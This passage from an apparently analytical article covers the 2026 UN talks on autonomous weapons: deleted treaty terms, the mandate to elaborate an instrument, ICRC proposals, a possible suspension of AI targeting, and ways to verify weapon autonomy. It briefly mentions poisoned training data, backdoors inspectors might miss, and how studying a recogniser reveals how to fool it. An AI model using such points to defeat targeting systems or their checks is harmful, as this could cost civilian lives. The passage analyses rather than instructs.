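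The ICRC took a position between them. Its delegate said that existing law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon, but does require people to control its effects in a particular attack. A boundary programmed into a drone can limit harm from a flaw that no one has noticed. But the boundary provides no way to detect that a soldier inside it is surrendering, and a person who set it six hours earlier can't see the surrender.

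Other changes affect data more directly. The chair dropped a paragraph against making or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law. According to the United Nations transcript for 3 September, he did so because some delegations rejected its "shall" as treaty language, while a weaker verb might have diluted existing duties. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch reports that the final text also leaves out design and development, ethical considerations, and all four of the qualities that the ICRC had wanted to keep. It blames several states, including Russia and the United States. According to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, Washington had sought flexibility in areas including human judgement.

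The chair acknowledged that some delegations did not consider the four deleted terms to be agreed terms in the law of armed conflict, and "explainable" has no settled meaning for a model with millions of parameters. But the deletion removed the words that came closest to requiring evidence about how a weapon behaves. Engineers choose training data during design and development, so a text mainly about use addresses problems in that data only after they are already in the model.

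The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the later preparatory meeting, records the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, listing the main elements that remained in the report. They include a working definition, restrictions based on existing law, measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and expected effects. The definition depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended, so a maker could not avoid it by advertising a self-targeting drone as mainly a reconnaissance aircraft.

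Türkiye joined the consensus with a list of reservations. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the references to control set no new legal standard and that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data sets. Few states that build such weapons would likely dispute the point about data.

### A mandate to elaborate

The states that met in Geneva from 16 November had to decide what to do with this report. According to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. By September, 70 of the 128 parties to the CCW had backed negotiations. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries favoured binding rules by November,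 while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The CCW decides by consensus, so a single party can block a proposal that most others support.

The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November with a compromise. Experts now have two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Some delegations had objected to the verb "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open", Anews reports. The ICRC said it "regrets" the failure to agree on a clear and immediate negotiating mandate. It pointed to a UN General Assembly committee resolution from a month earlier, in which 163 states had called for negotiations.

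Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as governments did to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China joined neither of those treaties. A treaty on autonomous weapons might discourage its members from buying them and make their use more shameful for everyone else, but the largest developers would remain free to continue.

### A treaty, existing law or a suspension

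The case for new binding rules is strongest in the ICRC's specific proposals. The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not risk killing civilians, the wounded or soldiers trying to surrender. It would allow autonomous weapons to attack objects only if those objects are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. The status of a tank does not change with its use, whereas a civilian bus is a lawful target only while it carries troops.

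That second rule would considerably reduce the risk from outdated data, because a weapon that may attack only tanks doesn't depend on anyone having recently updated the status of a school. It would not prevent every data failure, since a recogniser trained on poisoned data could still classify a farm truck as a tank. Austria also argues for a treaty on the broader ground that separate national interpretations could weaken the law.

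Russia's delegate replied at the preparatory meeting that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons with AI, that such weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own methods of control. Other states have made better versions of this argument, which is easy to dismiss when it comes from a government at war. Singapore pointed out that an air defence system may have seconds to respond, so a duty to keep human judgement in effect throughout would be impossible to meet. The law already forbids attacks whose effects nobody can limit, and the ICRC agrees that its own idea of control follows from that law. A detailed treaty could also outlaw a design that later proves safer than the alternatives.

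The two sides disagree more about who decides beforehand whether a weapon is good enough than about which attacks are wrong. Existing law leaves that decision to the state that wants the weapon, which usually decides in secret. This works tolerably for a bomb whose blast others can measure, but much less well for a learned model, because only the owner has the data and tests that provide the evidence. A treaty would improve on existing law mainly if it required specific tests and limits, rather than merely repeating the duty to exercise judgement.

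Neither position deals with decision support, which the Geneva definition leaves out. Some critics want armed forces to suspend AI-based targeting, and they can cite the duty to verify. No military appears to have published how often its reviewers catch wrongly nominated targets. In the 2024 evaluation of Maven, the software identified objects correctly less often than human analysts did. The critics argue that an army that cannot show its checks work should not use software to multiply the number of targets that depend on them.

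The objection to a suspension is that it returns the work to people whose error rate is also unknown. The crew of the Vincennes had correct data on their screens and shot down an airliner anyway, and soldiers under fire may die while staff search for a launcher by hand. Armed forces could partly answer this objection by keeping the software for incoming missiles and plainly military vehicles, and suspending its use to nominate people and buildings as targets until a planted-error exercise shows that reviewers catch its mistakes at the pace of real operations. The case for this narrower suspension is strong, because a wrong nomination of a person or building is hard to recognise from an image and often kills civilians.

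### What an inspector could check

Arms inspectors can count missiles and measure their launch tubes, but they learn little about autonomy from counting drones, because an operator-guided drone and one that chooses its own targets may contain the same parts. A crew can switch modes in the time it takes to load a file, and switch back before an inspection.

Even if a state let foreign inspectors examine its software, the inspection would give limited assurance. The inspectors could not be sure that the model they saw was the one in use, and they might miss a backdoor in it. States also have legitimate reasons to refuse, because someone who can study a recogniser can work out how to fool it, and its training pictures may reveal which sensors took them and from where. Human review is even harder to inspect, because a crew that takes ten minutes over each target in front of inspectors may spend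 only 20 seconds in war.

Limits on hardware and use are easier to check. Wreckage can show how large a warhead was and whether a drone carried an antenna, as it did in Zaporizhzhia. Investigators can compare the place and time of a strike with a declared limit on area or duration. The December draft set a loose standard because it accepted a self-destruct mechanism in place of a way to switch the weapon off, so a drone with no radio could have complied by using a self-destruct timer.

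Auditors could also sample records like those the U.S. Senate bill would require. If 5% of strikes lacked the required review, a random sample of 60 complete records would include at least one such strike about 95% of the time. A unit could still leave a strike out of the log, so auditors should compare the number of recorded strikes with the number of munitions used. Congress or an independent office could do this with classified files. Rival countries could probably check each other's records only as part of an agreed investigation of a particular incident.

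States could prepare for such an investigation without revealing secrets in advance. Before fielding a model, a government could deposit digital fingerprints of the model, its training data and its test records with a neutral body. After a disputed strike, the government would show the files to an agreed investigator, who would check them against the fingerprints. If someone recovered the weapon's computer, the investigator could check the model on it too. The fingerprints would stop a government from rewriting its test records after the strike without being detected, but a match would not show that the data had been sound.
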